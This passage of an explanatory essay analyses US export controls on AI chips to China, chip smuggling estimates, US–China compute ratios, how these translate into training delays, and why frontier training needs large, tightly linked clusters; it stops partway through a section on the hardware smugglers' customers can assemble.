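# Chip smuggling into China and the case for keeping large clusters of AI chips out of the country

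## AI chips, training clusters and the US export rules

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. An AI chip is a processor used for the arithmetic of neural networks, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company Nvidia. One purpose of the restriction is to stop Chinese developers from assembling large clusters, which are groups of AI chips with fast connections between them. Companies use these clusters to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Smugglers have still moved restricted chips into China. The best public estimate is that they had smuggled the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export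 controls, which it has both tightened and loosened since 2022.

### What a training run does

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The computer uses the current parameters to predict each next token, or word fragment, in a batch of text. It measures the error, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce it, and makes those changes. A large training run repeats this with new batches roughly a million times.

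As a rule of thumb, training a model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for working out the corrections. Meta's Llama 3.1, a large open model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By that rule, its training took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on numbers with a fractional part. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion of these a second, and in a big run it reaches perhaps 40% of that. A single H100 would therefore need about 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,384 of them, which cuts the time to about ten weeks.

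Memory is the other reason for using many chips. At two bytes each, Llama's parameters fill 810 gigabytes, while an H100 holds 80. Training also needs several more stored numbers for every parameter. Engineers therefore split the model across many chips, which pass intermediate results to one another within every round of the loop. They also run many copies of the model on different text, and the copies must pool their corrections before the next round can start. Slow connections leave expensive chips idle during both kinds of exchange.

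Inference means running the finished model for users. It skips the corrections made to the parameters in training, so each token takes about two operations per parameter instead of six. One server, or a few, can hold a whole copy of the model and answer requests without exchanging data with other servers. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each token, so the bottleneck is often memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. When many users are served at once, each reading of the parameters serves many requests, and arithmetic speed matters more. Training can also include inference, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and generating those attempts is inference work.

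### The chips and the H100-equivalent

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs get most of their speed from tensor cores, small circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the first generation, in 2017, multiplied two four-by-four grids of numbers and added a third in each clock cycle. They find that the chips' speed on 16-bit numbers has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth have taken more than three years to double. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but they take up less memory and allow faster arithmetic.

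The table gives rounded peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic. The figures come from the chips' makers, except those for the Ascend chips, which are commonly quoted estimates. Hopper and Blackwell are successive generations of Nvidia chips, and the A100 belongs to an older generation, Ampere.

| Chip | Speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | H100-equivalents | US export status for China, late 2026 |
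|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | 312 | 2.0 | 0.3 | Restricted since 2022; within the 2026 limits for case-by-case review |
| H100 (Hopper) | 989 | 3.35 | 1 | Same as the A100 |
| H200 (Hopper) | 989 | 4.8 | 1 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| H20 (Hopper) | 148 | 4.0 | 0.15 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 8 | 2.3 | Presumption of denial |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 8 | 2.3 | Presumption of denial |
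| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 800 | 3.2 | 0.8 | Chinese chip, no US export needed |

H100-equivalents (H100e) measure a quantity of chips by the number of H100s that would have the same total processing speed. A thousand B200s are about 2,300 H100e, while a thousand H20s are only about 150. The unit allows different kinds of chips to be added together, but it leaves out many differences between them other than processing speed.

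Counting chips in H100 equivalents leaves out memory and networking. The H200 counts the same as the H100, although it reads its memory over 40% faster. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 but can be faster when a model is answering a single user. If the model has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, an H20 can read through them 57 times a second and an H100 only 48 times. A thousand H100s also count the same whether they are in one cluster or scattered across server rooms, though only the cluster is much use for a large training run.

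How chips compare in speed also depends on the number format. The B200 and B300 are equally fast at 16 bits, but the B300 is faster at 4 bits, a format that Hopper chips have no hardware for. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to comparing an old chip at 16 bits with a new one at 4, which they estimate nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first controls, issued in October 2022, covered advanced chips, some computers containing them, and the equipment for making them. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the strategic goals as impairing Chinese AI and supercomputing by cutting off high-end chips, and keeping China from making such chips, or the tools for making them, itself. The rule covered a chip only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips.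 Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in AI arithmetic but had slower links between chips.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test, closing the gap it had left, and made total processing performance (TPP) the main yardstick. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, against a main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, for the Chinese market. BIS also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, to its trade blacklist (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). From November 17, 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. BIS reaffirmed this requirement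 in May 2026 (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*, 2026).

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have sorted the world into tiers, with few limits for close allies, caps on chips for most other countries and a near-total bar for China. It also added a control on the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration never applied it. On May 13, two days before the rule was due to take effect, BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. In the same announcement, BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate US export controls.

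**April to September 2025** Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April, when the US government told the company that it needed one. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. In July the administration reversed its position and assured Nvidia that it would grant licences. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of that month over alleged security risks in the H20, and Chinese officials later discouraged companies in the country from buying it.

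In late 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. BIS had previously reviewed applications for such chips under a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refused them. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 TPP, has memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, and was already on sale in the United States. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet these criteria, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not.

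The exporter has to meet a long list of conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay any order from a US customer or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve US users.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote users, and the application must list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

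Only exports from the United States qualify. Shipments straight from Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to a Chinese company's data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that sending the chips through an American laboratory also lets the US government collect a 25% tariff. They cite an estimate that the cap would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s.

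The change was large by any measure, though its size again depends on the number format. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it could cut the performance gap between banned and permitted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The second figure seems to be based on the newest Blackwell chips' speed in 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, a B300 is only about 2.3 times as fast as an H200.

**H200 sales in 2026.** Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but few chips shipped at first. The head of BIS told Congress on July 14 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that, as of August, the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent had each just received about 10,000. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under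 case-by-case import licenses* (2026), US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

Beijing was now holding back imports of Nvidia chips because it wanted companies to use Chinese processors wherever they could, above all for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from early November, described some 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law the chips had already reached China, but they still needed Chinese permission to enter the mainland.

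On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips in the quarter to October 25, and its forecast for the following quarter includes no such sales.

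The $2.4 billion in revenue is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips. It works out to $4,000 per chip, and an H200 costs several times that. At around $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or they may have come through other sellers. The count, which comes from two unnamed people, may also be too high.

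A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 finally removed most of the diffusion framework. It also requires licences for chips bound for data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

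### Four routes to compute

Chinese developers can get compute, the processing capacity for training or running models, in four ways, and public argument often runs them together.

Companies can legally export AI chips to China if they have a US licence or if the chips are too weak to need one. In large numbers, the weaker chips can still provide substantial computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards in 2026, worth over $35 billion at list price.

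Smuggling means physically moving controlled chips into China in violation of US export controls. Taking an H200 from Hong Kong into Shenzhen without Beijing's approval evades a Chinese import policy, but it may not break any US rule if the chip goes to the buyer named on the US export licence.

With rental abroad, also called remote access, the chips stay in a third country and the Chinese customer uses them over a network. The customer can use them only as long as both the owner and the government with jurisdiction over the owner allow it.

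Domestic production means Chinese-designed chips, such as Huawei's Ascend line. It is not wholly domestic, since Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make about two million of the chiplets used in Ascend processors.

The same company can rent computing power to Chinese customers from abroad and also smuggle chips into China. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The chips in its Malaysian data centres supply rented computing power, while any sent on to China would be smuggled. Nvidia's sales records alone would not show which chips stayed in Malaysia and which went to China.

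## The argument that fewer chips mean slower frontier training

People who want to keep AI chips out of China mostly reason as follows:

1. How capable a frontier model is depends on how much compute its developer has.
2. Training at the frontier takes more advanced chips than China can make.
3. Without imported chips, Chinese developers will therefore have smaller clusters.
4. Developers with smaller clusters will match a given frontier model later, or will release weaker ones.
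5. The delay is worth what it costs.

The first four are partly testable with numbers. The fifth is a judgement about military risk, AI safety and diplomacy, and people who accept the other four still disagree about it.

### Who makes the argument

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), makes a broad version of this argument. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he writes that the October 2022 controls were meant to make the American lead in AI as large as possible by making it hard for China to develop or run models at scale. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves chips as the one clear American advantage. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, similarly calls compute the likely decisive factor. The "AI 2027" forecasters write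 in the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* that "in the end, it all comes down to compute."

American officials have disagreed about how large the lead should be. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wanted "as large of a lead as possible". The Trump administration has reportedly planned to sell China chips about 18 months behind the best. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, would allow sales only while American data centres have at least ten times the AI compute of Chinese ones. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) describes all three positions and proposes its own target of around 8 or 9 to 1.

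Support in Congress for tighter limits grew in November 2026, after Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. His departure followed reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Members were pressing for at least four bills:

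- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that it would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track where their advanced chips are.
- The Match Act would press US allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China.
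- The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad.

On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Lennart Heim, who studies compute policy, holds a narrower version of this argument. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year but still defended the controls. He thinks the controls do more to limit how many models a country can develop and how widely it can use them than to stop any single training run.

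### How large the compute advantage is

The most detailed public estimates come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a paper by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China if there were no exports or smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 exports were unrestricted.

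The first range is easy to reconstruct from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which IFP published six weeks earlier. IFP expected American chip companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, with three quarters, or about 5.2 million, going to buyers in the United States. For China it assumed 167,000, which it got by averaging two forecasts for Huawei and adding 50% for other Chinese companies. Dividing 5.2 million by 167,000 gives a ratio of 31.

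The ratio of 31 depends on the number format. IFP's first calculation used total processing performance, the measure in the export rules, which counts the B300's fast 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits the B300 scores a third lower, and the ratio drops to about 21. IFP also considered a case in which American developers use 4-bit arithmetic wherever it is useful. There it counted 70% of US output at three times its 8-bit speed, which raises the ratio to 49. Chinese and Hopper chips cannot do 4-bit arithmetic, so China gets almost none of this gain. When IFP wrote, it knew of no frontier developer using the extra 4-bit speed for training.

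The H200 scenarios need more assumptions, because IFP adapted them from scenarios for a Blackwell chip. In the most cautious Blackwell scenario, Chinese buyers took 26% of Nvidia's planned output, matching China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. In a middle case they stockpiled 45%, and in the most aggressive one Google and other American chip designers also sold to China. For the H200, IFP kept Chinese spending the same but assumed it would buy only 70% as much computing power, because an H200 cluster does less 8-bit training per dollar than a B300 cluster. It then added Chinese subsidies of up to $15 billion and some smuggled Blackwells.

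IFP also varied its assumption about whether extra Chinese orders lead to extra production. If factories are already full, each chip made for China leaves one fewer for other buyers, and the ratio falls faster. The summary's range combines all of these assumptions. The body of the report gives 4.0 to 1.3 if everyone computes at 8 bits, and 6.7 to 2.1 if American companies use 4 bits at scale, so its lowest figure is 1.3, compared with 1.2 in the summary.

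The January rule capped H200 sales and Beijing then held the chips back, so neither end of the estimate describes what happened in 2026. IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in volume, and McGuire called Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Beijing was still keeping H200s out of the mainland eleven months later, which suggests both underestimated how much it wanted its companies to use Chinese chips.

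The scenario with no smuggling did not happen either. In its October report, IFP also modelled a ban that smugglers partly evade, taking 4% of American output. That is 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than everything IFP expected China to make, so it would more than double China's supply and cut the advantage from 31 times to between 11 and 12.

Other estimates of the compute advantage measure different things.

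| Source | What the ratio compares | US compute for each unit of Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Advanced AI chips held in 2024 | 5 |
| RAND | Total compute capacity, 2025 | About 10 in the text, 6.4 in a chart |
| AI Frontiers | Total compute, April 2026 | 9 to 12 |
| IFP | New compute in 2026, no exports, 4% smuggled | 11 to 12 |
| IFP | New compute in 2026, no exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 |
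| IFP | New compute in 2026, unrestricted H200 exports | 1.2 to 6.7 |

Moolenaar's rule would be hard to apply with numbers like these. If the true ratio is somewhere between 9 and 12, a cut-off of 10 is within the margin of error, and officials could not tell whether to allow sales. Smuggling contributes a lot of the uncertainty. On the figures in *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, the 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025 would be roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about two million. If the ratio is exactly 10 to 1 at that total, using the low smuggling estimate of 290,000 would raise it to about 12, and using the high estimate of 1.6 million would lower it to about 7.

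### From fewer chips to a later model

Suppose a training run needs 10²⁷ FLOP. That is twice Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known run. The time it takes is:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. For example, an H100 has a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them together do about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the run takes about 290 days. On 20,000 H100s it takes about four years. Eight-bit arithmetic would roughly halve both times, since it doubles the H100's top speed.

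No company would plan a four-year run. Epoch AI finds economic reasons to expect that runs longer than about nine months are a mistake, because a developer who waits for better chips and methods can start later and still end up with the better model. A lab with 20,000 H100s would more likely stop at nine months, after about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a fifth of the computation originally planned. A chip shortage therefore first produces a smaller model, and the delay is the time until the lab can train the larger one.

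A second formula gives a rough length for that delay:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth of the leader's compute)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives how long ago the leader had as much compute as the follower has now. If the leader has five times as much and its compute grows fourfold a year, the answer is ln 5 ÷ ln 4, or about 1.2 years. These figures are also only illustrative, and the answer depends a good deal on the growth rate.

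Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. McGuire uses a factor of 4.2. The total power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 a year. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), estimates that world AI capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. The faster rates suit comparisons of the largest training runs, and the slower ones suit comparisons of whole countries.

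| Compute ratio | Lag if compute grows 2.5× a year | Lag at 4× a year | Lag at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (IFP, H200 exports, low end) | 0.2 years | 0.1 years | 0.1 years |
| 5 | 1.8 years | 1.2 years | 1.0 years |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 21 (IFP, no exports or smuggling, low end) | 3.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 49 (IFP, no exports or smuggling, high end) | 4.2 years | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |

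The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so big changes in the ratio make modest changes in the lag. At fourfold annual growth, each doubling of the US compute advantage adds six months, whether it goes from 5 to 10 or from 20 to 40. Stricter enforcement therefore adds less time when enforcement already works well. A given drop in the ratio shortens the lag more when the ratio is already low. A fall from 49 to 10 takes about 1.1 years off the lag, while a fall from 10 to 1.2 takes off about 1.5 years and leaves almost no lag.

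The formula also assumes that the best Chinese lab is as far behind the best American lab as China is behind the United States, which need not be true. Barath Harithas argues in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the right measure is whether China can gather enough chips for one lab to keep up, not the national total. He estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, most of them weaker. China's total would be plenty for a cluster of 100,000 chips, the scale of the largest American training runs when he wrote, and possibly for one of 300,000 to 500,000. His case for the controls depends on the growth of frontier runs, which may need millions of chips by 2030. He expects that a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips will not be enough for runs of that size.

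McGuire calculated that splitting three million H200s equally between four Chinese companies in 2026 would give each 750,000, nearly three times as many as the largest data centre then held. Epoch AI estimates that by November 2026 the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Each company's share would now build a cluster half that size.

Chinese clusters may be small for lack of money as well as chips. Brookings blames both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. McGuire thinks the low spending results from the controls, since Chinese companies cannot buy the chips they would spend the money on. The reported order by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for more than $35 billion of Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 supports his view, at least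 for the biggest companies, though a start-up may well be limited by money before chips.

Selling China only older chips does little to keep its clusters small, since a buyer can make up for slower chips with more of them. IFP estimates that a Chinese lab could use H200s to match an American training cluster at about 50% extra cost, and the Chinese government could subsidise part of that. This is why IFP and McGuire worry about the number of chips as much as their quality.

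### Better algorithms

The first premise is true only up to a point, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. This is called algorithmic progress, and it includes better model designs, cleaner data and better training methods. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, which does about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

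Researchers disagree about how fast better methods reduce the need for compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that, for Meta's Llama models, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised the capability score by 0.18, while a year of better methods raised it by 0.30 with no extra compute. A year of better methods was therefore worth e^(0.30/0.18), or roughly five times as much compute, with a 95% interval of 2 to 10. An older estimate by Ho and colleagues, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), is a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but Whitfill has argued that the true figure may be ten times smaller. Spread over eleven years, the two figures are closer, at about 2.5 times and 2 times a year.

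The lab with 20,000 H100s could do 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months, but it wanted 10²⁷. To make up the difference without new chips, it needs methods about 5.3 times as efficient. That would take about a year if efficiency improved by a factor of five each year, and under two years if it improved by a factor of 2.5.

How much this weakens the argument depends on what the controls are for. The leader uses better methods too, so if both sides improve at the same rate, the follower reaches each level of capability sooner but stays just as far behind. Algorithmic progress is therefore little threat to the aim of keeping a US lead. But if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability out of China, the controls can only delay it, and fairly briefly.

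The lead shrinks if Chinese developers improve faster, and a shortage of chips gives them a reason to try. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the controls raised costs and uncertainty in China while its developers turned to compute-efficient models, software optimisation and chips that complied with the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that withholding chips generally encourages smuggling, domestic chipmaking and algorithms that need less compute.

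One reply is that finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to try many ideas at a reasonable scale before they know which ones work. Epoch AI points out that two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not removed their need for those experiments. The second reply is that Chinese labs publish many of their models openly, so American labs can also copy Chinese efficiency gains and apply them to far more chips.

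It is also unclear whether new methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones. If they do, labs with less compute gain less from the same discovery. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calls this a central open question, and the data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* were too sparse to test it in detail.

GPT-5 is an awkward case for the first premise. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT, but it trained GPT-5 with less than it had used for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the old trend to return, though perhaps not for long, and noted that OpenAI was still adding chips. The company still needed compute but was putting less of it into the final training run.

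### What the rest of the compute is for

Final training runs use only a small share of a frontier lab's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users (inference), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

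Heim bases his version of the argument on this. He compares AI compute to factory equipment: a country with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many products or sell them widely. The figures support this comparison. China has about two million H100e inside the country, twenty times what the 290-day run above requires, so a government that badly wanted one frontier model could find the chips for it. But all of China's developers, cloud companies and state users share that total, and OpenAI alone used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. The five American labs that Epoch AI tracks used about 6.1 million between them.

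On Heim's account, the controls mainly reduce how many Chinese labs can compete, how many ideas they can test, and how many people and businesses they can serve. He describes AI systems as virtual employees. With ten times the compute, the United States can put ten times as many of them to work, including on AI research. This research feeds back into training, because a country that can run more AI researchers should improve its models faster.

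A strong Chinese model does not count against Heim's argument, because he expected one. This makes the argument harder to refute, and also somewhat harder to test. It would count against him if Chinese companies deployed AI as widely as American ones, or ran as many experiments, on much less compute. He also thinks the effect on single training runs may grow. He estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s could take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which would use more power and make the engineering harder. These problems get worse as frontier runs get larger.

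Heim and Harithas agree that China can get enough chips for one large training run today, but they disagree about whether that matters. If a single very capable model could give its owner a lasting advantage, as Harithas thinks strategic planners believe, a tenfold lead in compute matters little once the weaker side has enough to train one. But if national strength comes from using AI throughout the economy, a country's total compute matters more than the size of its largest cluster.

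### Whether the delay is worth having

The US government gives military reasons first. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which IFP quotes, says advanced AI compute enables "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities", and that denying it to adversaries is a matter of national security. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington, accepts that aim but thinks blocking even the H20 went too far. It argues that American chipmakers need foreign sales to pay for their next generation of products, and that the controls push China to build its own chip industry.

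The military case for limiting large clusters is stronger for some uses of AI than for others. Such limits will not stop an army from getting the few servers it needs to run a finished model. But a chip shortage is an obstacle for military planners who want the newest models or want to analyse intelligence on a national scale, because these uses need far more chips.

Some people want the delay because it could make AI development safer. If the leading American lab is a year ahead of Chinese labs, it can spend several months testing a dangerous model or making it secure without being overtaken, which it couldn't do with a lead of six weeks. The reasoning is sound, but the export rules don't require labs to use their lead that way. Also, the companies closest behind an American lab are usually other American labs, which chip controls on China don't slow down.

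*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes a related safety argument about oversight, supporting export controls as one of the few tools that can stop a dangerous build-up of compute in advance, since officials act at the border before anyone has the chips. It proposes a global regime that would judge each buyer and its intended use. American policy goes mainly by country, so Chinese developers face a presumption of denial for Blackwells however careful they are, while even a reckless American developer can buy as many as it can pay for.

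Critics reply that the controls could make AI more dangerous by turning its development into a race. If both governments believe that the winner will dominate the next century, neither has much reason to slow down for safety, and openly trying to hold China back gives Beijing grounds for believing it. Supporters answer that the race was under way before October 2022, and that a larger gap eases the pressure by giving the leader time to be cautious. Both effects are plausible, but the second depends on the leader feeling safe, and judging by American debate about China's progress, the United States does not seem to.

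Beijing objects mainly on grounds of trade. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, who called on the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" and to respect free trade. That complaint is somewhat weaker now that Beijing is blocking imports of American chips that Washington has approved.

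The controls may also deprive the two countries of a chance to cooperate on AI safety. In CFR's podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, with McGuire as the guest, the host suggests that within two or three years the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could become a model for negotiating AI safety between nations. That comparison offers supporters of the controls some encouragement, because Washington and Moscow agreed the treaty in the middle of the Cold War and it works partly by restricting who can get the means to make a bomb. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* likewise compares training AI models to enriching uranium, since advanced AI chips are also rare and costly. A treaty on AI would probably need control over chips to work.

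But the nuclear treaty also promised help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. The United States has made China no such offer on chips. A Chinese lab that admitted safety inspectors would still face a presumption of denial if it tried to buy a Blackwell chip.

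## Why the chips have to be gathered in large clusters

The run-time formula divides the work evenly among a developer's chips, which assumes that they can all join the same run. They can do so only if they exchange results fast enough. China had about two million H100e at the end of 2025, but the satellite survey in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) suggests that its largest known AI sites in late 2026 have only around 80,000 each. Whether a developer can make up for this by linking sites depends on how much data the chips have to exchange and how often.

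### One step of a synchronised run

Engineers divide a large run among chips in three main ways, usually all at once:

- Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic of a single layer of the model between chips.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips.
- Data parallelism trains several copies of the model, each on different text.

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links because the chips exchange partial results several times within every layer. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers, with about four exchanges in each. If every exchange had to cross 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre, which takes roughly 5 milliseconds, the delays would add about 2.5 seconds to each round of prediction and correction. Engineers therefore keep this traffic inside one server or rack.

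Data parallelism is less demanding. The copies of the model exchange their corrections, known as gradients, only once per training step, and then all apply the average. But no copy can start the next step until the slowest has sent its gradients.

One slow or broken chip can stall thousands of others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, points out that rare failures become routine in large clusters. The team's simulations used a deliberately harsh rate of one failure per chip per year, at which a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every five minutes.

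The table shows how long a single link would take to send one full set of gradients for a model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter.

| Link | Speed in one direction (gigabytes per second) | Time to send 144 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in an eight-chip H100 server | 450 | 0.3 seconds |
| Between chips in a 72-chip Blackwell rack | 900 | 0.2 seconds |
| Between servers in a data centre, per chip | 50 | 3 seconds |
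| Business internet connection between cities | 1.25 | 2 minutes |
| Slow internet upload (110 megabits per second) | 0.014 | 3 hours |

The first two speeds come from Nvidia's specifications and the next two from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* Real runs use many links at once and overlap some of the sending with computing, so the times are only useful for comparison. A step in a large run takes a few seconds, which is slow enough for an ordinary data-centre network to keep up with but too fast for an internet connection. This is why the October 2022 rule covered chips based on their link speed as well as their computing speed.

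Gathering chips in one cluster also has limits, because each chip added to a training run increases the amount of data that has to move every second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that, with the technology of the time, runs of up to three months would become inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 40 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, so the limit did not yet matter in practice.

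### What smugglers' customers can build

According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, centralised training assumes fast links in a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. Smuggled chips can violate all three assumptions, because they arrive as loose cards and eight-chip servers, often of different generations, and go to many separate buyers.

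Loose cards are the least useful for large runs. They plug into ordinary servers and typically have fast links only to a neighbouring card, if at all. An eight-chip server is much more useful because its chips have fast links to one another and it has network ports for connecting to other servers.

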